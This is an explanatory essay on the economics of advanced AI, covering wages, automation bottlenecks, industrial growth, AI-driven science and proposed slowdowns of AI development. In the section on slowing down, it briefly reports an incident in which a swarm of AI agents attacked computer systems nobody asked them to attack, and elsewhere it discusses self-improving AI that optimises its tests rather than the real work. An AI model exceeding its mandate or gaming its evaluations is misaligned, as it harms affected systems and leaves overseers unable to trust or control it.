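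The two results differ mainly because Restrepo's economy has no compute before AGI, so people who leave it can take everything they need with them. In the simplified example, by contrast, people earned 100 only because plentiful machines did the other 90% of the tasks. Once those machines can work without people, their owners can use them elsewhere, and anyone who sets up a separate zone has to compete for them. Restrepo's guarantee still holds in the example, but only at the wage of 1 that people earned without machines. He accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources.

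Trammell and Korinek show how better robots can cut wages in this way. In their example, investors can put capital into robots that work alone or into equipment for people. If equipment earns a third of the income from production that uses workers, making robots four times as productive halves wages, because investors move money from equipment into robots. Workers would have to become twice as productive to offset this.

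Their long-run results depend on how closely machines can replace people, and on whether natural resources hold production back. If new technology improves only the machines, wages behave as follows:

| | Natural resources don't limit output | Natural resources limit output a little |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people | Wages rise very fast | Wages may rise or fall |
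| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |

If machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes for human workers, having a vast number of them makes the few remaining human contributions very valuable. If they are perfect substitutes, adding more machines doesn't raise wages, and people also have to compete with them for land.

The models agree more about the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work. In all four cases in the table it falls to zero. Wages can still rise as this happens. If the labour share starts at 60%, output grows a hundredfold and wages double, workers are better off but receive only 1.2% of national income. In Restrepo's model, most income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise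 expect computers and robots to become the scarce input once AI can do all the essential thinking, and their share of income to approach 100%.

Workers could keep a larger share of income if machines could reproduce themselves but people still had to provide much of what consumers buy. Trammell and Korinek find that the labour share can then stay constant while consumption grows rapidly, but only if consumers keep spending the same fraction of their money on human work. If explosive growth came from automated research alone, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, workers would probably also keep a positive share for as long as production required their labour.

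### Robots that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a physical version of the same loop, in which robots build factories that build more robots, as in Altman's essay. They call this an industrial explosion and think output could double every few years or even every few months.

The slower estimate is based on current construction times. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, excluding permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Suppose automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years and owners use 75% of them to build more factories. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. That is 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth, but it requires a very high rate of investment. If owners used only 25% of the factories to build more, growth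 would be about 12% a year.

The faster estimate is based on what a robot could earn. A robot that works almost around the clock puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee. If the employee costs $50,000 a year, the robot does work worth $250,000 a year. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and repairs. The robot would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another.

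This calculation works better for the first robots than for the billionth. A robot can earn $250,000 a year only while manual labour is expensive, and hundreds of millions of robots competing for the same work would push its price down. They would also need mines, factories and power supplies to work with, and these take longer to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that returns would fall as the market filled up, but they expect robots to get cheaper. If costs fell as they have for solar panels, by about 20% for each doubling of total production, making a billion robots a year would cut the cost of each by roughly 97.5%.

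Biology suggests that even faster growth is physically possible. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, and in ideal conditions a population can double its total weight in less than a week. Shulman thinks a machine economy that copied itself every few months could therefore be a conservative estimate. But flies find nearly everything they need in a piece of rotting fruit, whereas a robot needs refined metals and chips from a long chain of specialised factories. The comparison is good evidence that fast self-reproduction is possible, but little evidence of how soon engineers could achieve it.

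### Growth without much science

An economy can therefore grow quickly and become rich even if progress is bounded. With A at 1/3, an automated economy that invested 45% of its output would grow by 10% a year. After 30 years, its output would be 17 times larger, compared with 2.4 times at today's 3% growth rate. This would require no new discoveries after the invention of the machines that replaced the workers. If natural resources earned 5% of income and technology stopped improving, growth would gradually slow, but output would still be about 12 times larger after 30 years.

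The 20% growth in *A Medium Scenario* is harder to get from ordinary machines. The economy would have to invest three quarters of its output if A is 1/3, or a quarter if A is 1. The story's robots are cheap to rent, but for growth this fast they would also have to be cheap to build.

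## Could a few slow tasks hold growth down?

Machines probably won't take over every task at once. As long as people have to do some of the work, growth could stay modest even if the machines improve very fast. Economists call a task a weak link when production depends on it and it improves slowly, so that it limits total output. Similarly, better engines wouldn't have saved the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold.

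The growth economist Charles Jones has developed this argument furthest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, suggest a related reason why American productivity has disappointed since the 1970s. Innovation clustered in a few industries, and an industry gains less from its own advances when its suppliers don't improve.

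### Five slow tasks out of a hundred

Economists usually combine tasks with this formula:

Y = (sum of w × q^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output, q is the quantity of each task, and w is the task's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 when every task is essential. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (sum of w/q)

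In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each, every q is 1, and so is output. Machines then take over 95 of the tasks and do a thousand times as much of each, while the other five stay as they were. The sum is now 0.95/1,000 + 0.05/1, or 0.05095, so output rises to 19.6 times its original level. Almost all of that sum comes from the five slow tasks, so even infinitely productive machines would raise output to only 20 times the original level.

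That leaves 95 people with nothing to do. If they all move to the five remaining tasks, each task has 20 workers instead of one, and output rises about 290-fold.

| Tasks that machines do | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks | Workers' share of income if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.6 times | 290 times | 72% |
| 99% | 91 times | 917 times | 9% |
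| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | close to 0 |

People would have a strong incentive to move into the five slow tasks. If nobody moved, those tasks would take up 98% of spending, and anyone able to do them could charge very high prices. (This is Baumol's cost disease, in which the things that improve slowly absorb most of the spending as everything else gets cheap.) But an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so output in the early years would be closer to the lower figure.

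Slow tasks limit output much more when the elasticity is lower. With 95% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.3, output rises to only 3.6 times its original level if the displaced workers stay idle, and to 72 times if they move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.2, the figures are 2.1 and 42.

Jones applies the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, Jones calculates that infinitely abundant software would make the United States about 2% richer. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be under 1%.

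In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, do the same for all office and other cognitive work. They suppose that this work earns a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would then raise output by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, but by less than 20% at 0.3. In the published version of his essay, Jones gets a gain of 19% even when cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. That gain is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2.

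These figures sound tiny for infinite intelligence, partly because the calculation treats the replaced office workers as idle. If those workers all took physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the Jones and Tonetti example would double to 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and reach about 48% at 0.3. The calculation also leaves out anything the infinite intelligence might invent.

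### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti's larger aim was to measure how much automation had contributed to growth and then to project it forward. In their model, either a person or a machine can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

A firm switches to a machine at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while a person would have gone on doing the task at much the same speed. This gives a simple equation:

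productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. The baseline covers everything that raises productivity, including people getting better at their tasks.

To fill in the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast firms had automated their tasks, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for what they call their "heroic measurement". For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do by hand. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task by a given year, and Jones and Tonetti took a plain average of the estimates.

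By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, since tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are often easy for machines. They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Because capital earned 35% of income on average, this advantage explains more than all of the 1.2% annual productivity growth, which leaves the baseline slightly below zero.

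They then imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. This would have removed 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Looms and adding machines would have become so cheap that improving them further hardly helped, and the economy would have been held back by people doing everything else by hand.

So growth came mostly from using machines for more tasks. That supports the sceptics' view less than it may seem, because a technology that can learn almost any task could extend automation to new tasks much faster than the combine harvester or the spreadsheet did.

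The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumed elasticity. At 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The ChatGPT estimates matter even more. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main result would largely disappear. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. This would reveal random errors but not a consistent tendency to overstate automation.

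They have better evidence that tasks substitute poorly. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they include the extra flexibility firms gain by automating more tasks. Similarly, computers' share of American business income rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips have become far more powerful. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

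### Two simulated futures

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research that improves the machines, and the improved machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth speeds up only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. The simulation has three versions, with different assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, full automation makes growth explode, while permanent human tasks eventually slow it to about 0.5% a year, below today's rate.

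In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines gained on people by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run American rate, so 2060 is more an indication of how long the process takes than a forecast. Automating the last weak links takes about 40 years, even with machines improving that fast everywhere.

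The strength of the loop between output and research explains most of the difference. Jones and Tonetti summarize it in a single number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. At 0.95, with the human share of tasks shrinking towards zero, growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. At 0.90, it would settle at 9%. Small errors in the inputs therefore completely change the long-run forecast but barely affect the forecast for the next few decades.

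The revisions to the paper illustrate this. In slides from January 2026 with the same title, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and got a loop strength of 1.40, so growth did explode in their baseline, after very roughly 178 years. Output in 2060 was 19% above trend, compared with 13% in the March draft used for the figures above. Jones's slides of 1 May give 15% and raise growth in the computer-like future to 13% by 2040. A later version used an elasticity of 0.2, according to a blogger who criticised it in July. In every version, if past trends continue, gains are modest until at least 2060.

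### Does the past tell us how fast machines will spread?

If firms kept automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share of tasks would take almost 80 years to fall from 19% to 5%. The rate rises over time in the simulations, but slowly if past trends continue. To bring the human share down to 1% by 2035, firms would have to automate more than a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, over ten times the historical rate. Most of the criticism of Jones and Tonetti is about whether AI could make automation that fast.

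Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks at once, whereas real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them up, because that would pay best. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, partly supports this point. In its model, machines learn from data, and when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data. Automation then keeps spreading instead of stalling at the hard tasks. Still, high rewards don't guarantee quick solutions. Companies have had good reason to automate driving for decades, and Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading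 more than 20 years after a famous robot race in 2005.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, meaning AI systems that can do a person's job and that firms can multiply by investing in them. This would remove the main drag on growth, the slow increase in human labour. But digital workers that could do every remaining task would amount to full automation, and any tasks they couldn't do would remain weak links. The proposal therefore changes the result only if digital workers can soon do nearly everything.

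Coey's most important objection is that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to several decades of history, while the reasons for expecting something new come mostly from the last three to five years. AI might make it easier to combine old ideas or choose promising experiments, which would change the equation for research. The computer-like simulation partly addresses this objection, since it lets the whole economy depart from its historical pattern. (Coey was responding to an earlier version in which output was only 4% above trend by 2040.) But the simulation copies the computer industry of 1987 to 2017, when computers improved very quickly but still needed people to program them for each new task.

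Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". The literature summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. So the existence of bottlenecks doesn't by itself settle whether growth will be bounded.

The July post, on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that machines will take over tasks that fast. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post relies on measurements by the research organisation METR, which show that the length of tasks AI can complete is rising rapidly, and claims that this trend will extend to physical work. In this view, robot software now mostly needs more data and computing power, and the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

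The post's argument is weakest where it extends to physical work. Success at writing software is good evidence that AI can learn many kinds of cognitive work, but physical work also requires robots with reliable hands, and someone has to manufacture millions of them. The post cites research on robot dexterity as an encouraging sign, but that research is a long way from producing a robot that can rewire an old house. The post's complaint about the data is fair, because the industry figures that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

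Jones accepts that technologists have been right about AI's progress over the last few years, but thinks they may be overlooking the obstacles to using it widely, according to Future Economist's report of one of his lectures. His favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job. The example shows how much a few remaining tasks can matter, but not how long it will be before machines can do those tasks too.

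### Checking the work and fixing the wiring

People might still have to check each piece of work that machines do. Suppose checking takes a twentieth of the time a person once needed to do the work. Once everyone works as a checker, output will be 20 times its old level, and faster machines can't raise it any further.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, similarly lists checking, legal liability and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems among the reasons firms don't automate everything they could. At the midpoint of its assumptions, AI can do 60% of tasks and firms let it do four fifths of those, so people keep just over half of all tasks. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they show how a large gap could persist even if the technology works.

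How long the gap lasts depends on why people do the checking. If they do it because they catch mistakes that machines miss, better machines will eventually make human checks unnecessary. Machines can already check a proof or run tests on a program, so the human share of the checking may shrink. If the law requires a doctor's signature, people will keep the task as long as governments enforce the rule. Governments may want to keep the rule even when it is expensive, since nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a very capable AI is trustworthy. But a company or country that skipped the checks could outproduce its rivals, which would pressure them to skip the checks too.

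People may also keep doing physical and personal work for a long time. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks would affect growth very differently. Rewiring is hard for robots because every old building is different, and an economy that couldn't do it would struggle to expand its factories and power supplies. Football is hard to automate mainly because spectators want to watch people, and a shortage of footballers wouldn't stop other industries from growing.

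According to the July post, the tasks left to people won't be ones Elon Musk needs to expand his empire. If robots can mine, build, repair and make chips, the number of robots can grow quickly even if every dementia patient still needs a human nurse. People would spend much of their income on nurses, so the usual growth statistics might look unimpressive even as the output of houses, vehicles and weapons soared. Slow tasks in care and entertainment would therefore limit how well off people felt more than how much the owners of machines could build.

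### When labour is no longer the bottleneck

Weak links mainly affect when post-scarcity arrives. Automating all office work might make a country 1.5 or 2 times as rich, an enormous change but far short of the abundance Altman and Musk predict. For their forecasts to come true, robots must also be able to do physical work soon. If the last tenth of tasks takes thirty years longer to automate than the rest, most of the abundance will arrive thirty years late.

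Weak links also delay part of the political danger in bounded progress. In the worked example, workers who move to the remaining tasks still receive 72% of all income when machines do 95% of the work, but only 9% when machines do 99%. People who do the last essential tasks can still strike or bargain, so they might lose their economic importance late and rather suddenly. Jones warns that weak links may speed up other risks, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before robots could do jobs such as teaching kindergarten.

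In the bounded-progress scenario, however, machines already do nearly all the work, so scarce labour does little to limit output. With 99% of tasks automated and the freed workers spread across the rest, output in the example is 917 times its old level, compared with 1,000 times under full automation. Any argument that output would stay limited in such an economy has to rest on a bottleneck other than labour, such as energy, land or the time it takes to build a power station.

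The July post goes too far in saying that the elasticity then stops mattering. The elasticity matters for any essential input, and some inputs are worse bottlenecks than labour because nobody can shift more of them to where they are needed. If 5% of spending goes on a resource whose supply can't grow, an elasticity of 0.5 means output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many robots there are. With an elasticity of 0.3, output can't quadruple. The steady share of income going to natural resources suggests that substitution is easier than this in practice.

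Even if a shortage of land or copper limited output to 20 times its old level, an automated economy would be rich enough to house and feed everyone well. Such a shortage also wouldn't be a reason to expect slow progress in medicine, because a new drug needs very little land or copper.

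## Could AI do most jobs without greatly speeding up science?

A person or machine has to discover each new drug. In the bounded-progress trajectory, machines can do nearly everyone's job, but discoveries come only moderately faster than before.

Research is a job, so full automation, strictly defined, would include it. But the world has only about 10 million researchers, roughly 0.3% of its workers. AI could automate almost every other job and leave researchers in theirs, and unemployment would be about the same as if it had replaced them too.

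Even if AI did most jobs, science could stay fairly slow for four reasons. AI might stall below the level of the best researchers. It might improve only at work that a computer can check. Discovery might depend more on experiments than on thinking. Or governments and AI companies might hold AI back on purpose.

### A ceiling below the best researchers

*A Medium Scenario* assumes that about 4% of people are still clearly smarter than the best models in spring 2027. In mathematics, that assumption already looks out of date. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall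 of AI mathematics has fallen!*

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outside mathematicians have not verified the collection, and OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions other AI results from this period, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proposed Lean proof of a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be.

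Mathematicians had already posed most of these famous questions, and research also involves deciding what to ask and what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and better models have come out since. Still, the agents could do the work research engineers are paid for without producing a result the experts would accept.

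So a general ceiling on AI's problem-solving now seems unlikely. Its research judgement could still hit a ceiling, though no one knows how long that would last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, better software and rising investment together multiply the effective computing power available to AI about tenfold each year. If each further gain in ability needs ten times as much computing as the last, progress will be steady at best. They also think AI could reach the limits of current methods by the end of the decade.

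Even if AI capabilities stalled, scientists would still have a great deal of cheap help. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten, so any research group could afford work that only the largest AI companies can pay for now. A limit on AI's judgement would slow science much less if every scientist with good judgement had a thousand AI assistants.

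### Can AI research remove the ceiling?

AI might also get past a ceiling by improving itself. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. In September, his company, Anthropic, estimated from ratings made by its own models that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Yet Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. These findings are compatible, because automating a quarter of the work needn't double the pace if the rest takes as long as before.

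In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out when AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Both capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do) have to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that people still do hold up everything else. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

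Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio:

efficiency returns = e / r

capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × r)

Here e is the growth rate of efficiency, and r is the growth rate of research effort. h is the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that METR finds models can complete with a 50% success rate, and s is the share of that growth due to better software. k measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. A ratio above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what it produces, which is more than enough to sustain the next doubling.

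With Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which barely meets the condition for efficiency. Capability returns are about 3.5, which comfortably meets the condition for capability. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it shows only whether AI could supply enough thinking to keep the loop going. It can't describe what happens once AI does all the research, because it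 always leaves some tasks to people.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency. It aims to measure how strongly AI progress responds to its inputs without deriving this from a detailed model of research tasks. According to Tadepalli, this approach requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data.

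Nobody can currently rule out a lasting slowdown in AI or a runaway acceleration. But even a runaway acceleration would happen in software, where an experiment can take minutes. Chemistry and medicine would speed up only if skill at AI research carried over to them and their own experiments were not too slow.

### Learning only what a computer can check

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to keep getting better at their tests without getting much better at the real work the tests stand for. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

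Reed argues that AI gets good at whatever it has the chance to practise, and that programming is ideal for this. The internet holds vast amounts of actual code, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. For most other work, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Training AI on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed points out that Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

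Reed argues that the usual answer, that AI will learn from fewer examples as people do, fails for the many tasks where no relevant examples exist. He doesn't think simulations can replace the missing examples, because an AI can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task is any good. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that in business some of the relevant information doesn't exist until a product reaches the market, because customers reveal what they want by buying or not buying.

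A better answer is that AI researchers might invent a method of learning on the job. A good chemist who moves into biology doesn't need a million worked examples, so such methods are possible. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. But they could run an imperfect but useful test by keeping some games, programming languages and scientific datasets out of the training material, then measuring how quickly each method learned them.

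AI could also get feedback from laboratory experiments. Biologists have long complained that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei answers that a powerful AI would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. Each experiment would show whether the idea behind it was right.

Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would suddenly emerge from an isolated data centre, but it gives little support to bounded progress. He expects AI to get the missing data by working throughout the economy, and machines that do most jobs would already have done so. A shortage of feedback would also delay the automation of ordinary jobs, since a computer can't easily check the work of a manager or a nurse.

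Reed's point can be adapted to explain why AI might do most jobs well before it gets good at choosing research. Workers in some jobs find out far more often than others whether they got something right. A delivery robot makes hundreds of deliveries a day, each with a clear result, and thousands of robots can pool their experience. Someone who picks a theory of Alzheimer's disease to pursue may wait ten years to learn whether it was a good choice. AI could therefore become excellent at most jobs while learning only slowly which research to pursue. This gap would last as long as experiments stayed slow and few.

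### Waiting for the experiment

Economists ask how much extra output one more worker adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". He thinks five things will limit those returns.

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
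- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- *People.* Laws, habits and governments slow many things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- *The laws of physics.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy.

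Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives a simple way to calculate the effect of the slow steps. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and AI makes it s times faster, then the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking ten times faster | Thinking instant | Thinking instant, everything else twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
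| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 20 times |

When thinking takes only 30% of the time, making it instant rather than ten times faster makes hardly any difference. Even a modest improvement in the experiments then helps more than any further gain in intelligence. A theoretical mathematician might be in the bottom row and a biologist who breeds mice in the top one, so AI could transform some sciences while speeding up others only a little.

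But the rule assumes a fixed list of experiments, and a better scientist might need fewer. Amodei expects slow steps to limit AI heavily at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. For example, it might replace an animal experiment with one on cells in a dish, or help build a bigger accelerator sooner. Some of his readers think he is too cautious, and ask how anyone could be confident that a given obstacle has no way around it. That can't be proved, but nobody has found the shortcuts yet, and looking for them also takes experiments.

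Amdahl's law also describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. If laboratories ran ten times as many projects, they could make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project still took eight years. The extra discoveries would only start to arrive after the first eight years. This weakens the case for bounded progress, because an economy full of cheap robots could build and staff the laboratories needed.

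Amodei gives a more direct argument that a lack of intelligence limits progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, and he thinks a larger number of talented researchers could find them at least ten times as fast. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many began as small projects, and that some could have come much earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes.

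The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because much of the 25 years was spent finding out what CRISPR did. Biologists did not show by experiment that it protects bacteria against viruses until 2007, about five years before they turned it into a gene-editing tool, though a cleverer scientist might have guessed its purpose much sooner. The repeat discoverers may also owe some of their success to better equipment and easier access to funding.

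Another reason to expect less than a tenfold gain is that the same rate of progress now takes more researchers than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in other fields. Tadepalli's basic explanation is that people can find each idea only once. AI researchers, for instance, have already made the easy gain of removing duplicated text from their training data.

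The Bloom team's figures for the American economy, used earlier in the idea production function, show how quickly a boost to research can wear off. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten and effort then stayed at that level. Technology would improve 5.6 times as fast at first, but by the time it had doubled, the pace would have fallen almost back to the old 1.25% a year. The doubling would take about 25 years instead of 55, so progress over that period would average only a little more than twice the old pace.

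AI research effort probably wouldn't stop growing after a single tenfold jump, since companies could keep adding chips. The estimates also cover the whole economy, and some fields may have plenty of easy discoveries left. Still, the calculation shows that a scientific workforce ten times the size of today's could produce close to the threefold acceleration in *A Medium Scenario*, even if AI is as good as people at research.

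### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also deliberately limit progress. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down how quickly they improve their models. He was worried about AI speeding up AI research, and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

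Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, but President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. That makes a long slowdown without China unlikely.

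On 30 November, the day OpenAI proposed its own limits on superintelligence, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that this limit could mean a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

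Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. Six METR researchers have also had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports these steps but adds that Anthropic and its competitors have kept announcing more powerful models. According to the article, a law may have a better chance in the new Democratic Congress, although Trump could veto it.

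These measures are too small to produce decades of bounded progress. If a company releases a new generation of models every six months and the waiting period adds to that, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8% and a 90-day wait by half. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models while it waited.

A small constraint could matter more if the feedback in AI research is as close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration as Tadepalli estimates. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent that acceleration. AI would still improve, but it would need more chips or more people to keep up the pace.

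Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. The ban could last long enough to matter if other countries had one too, and it would still allow AI to automate most jobs. But it wouldn't necessarily keep science slow. If the law allowed AI as good as the best human scientists, companies could speed up science by running millions of copies. Science would stay slow only if the law set a lower limit or the remaining scientific problems were too hard for anything short of superintelligence.

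A slowdown could even affect jobs more than science. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, a few laboratories would have the best AI scientists, while most workers would keep their jobs for longer.

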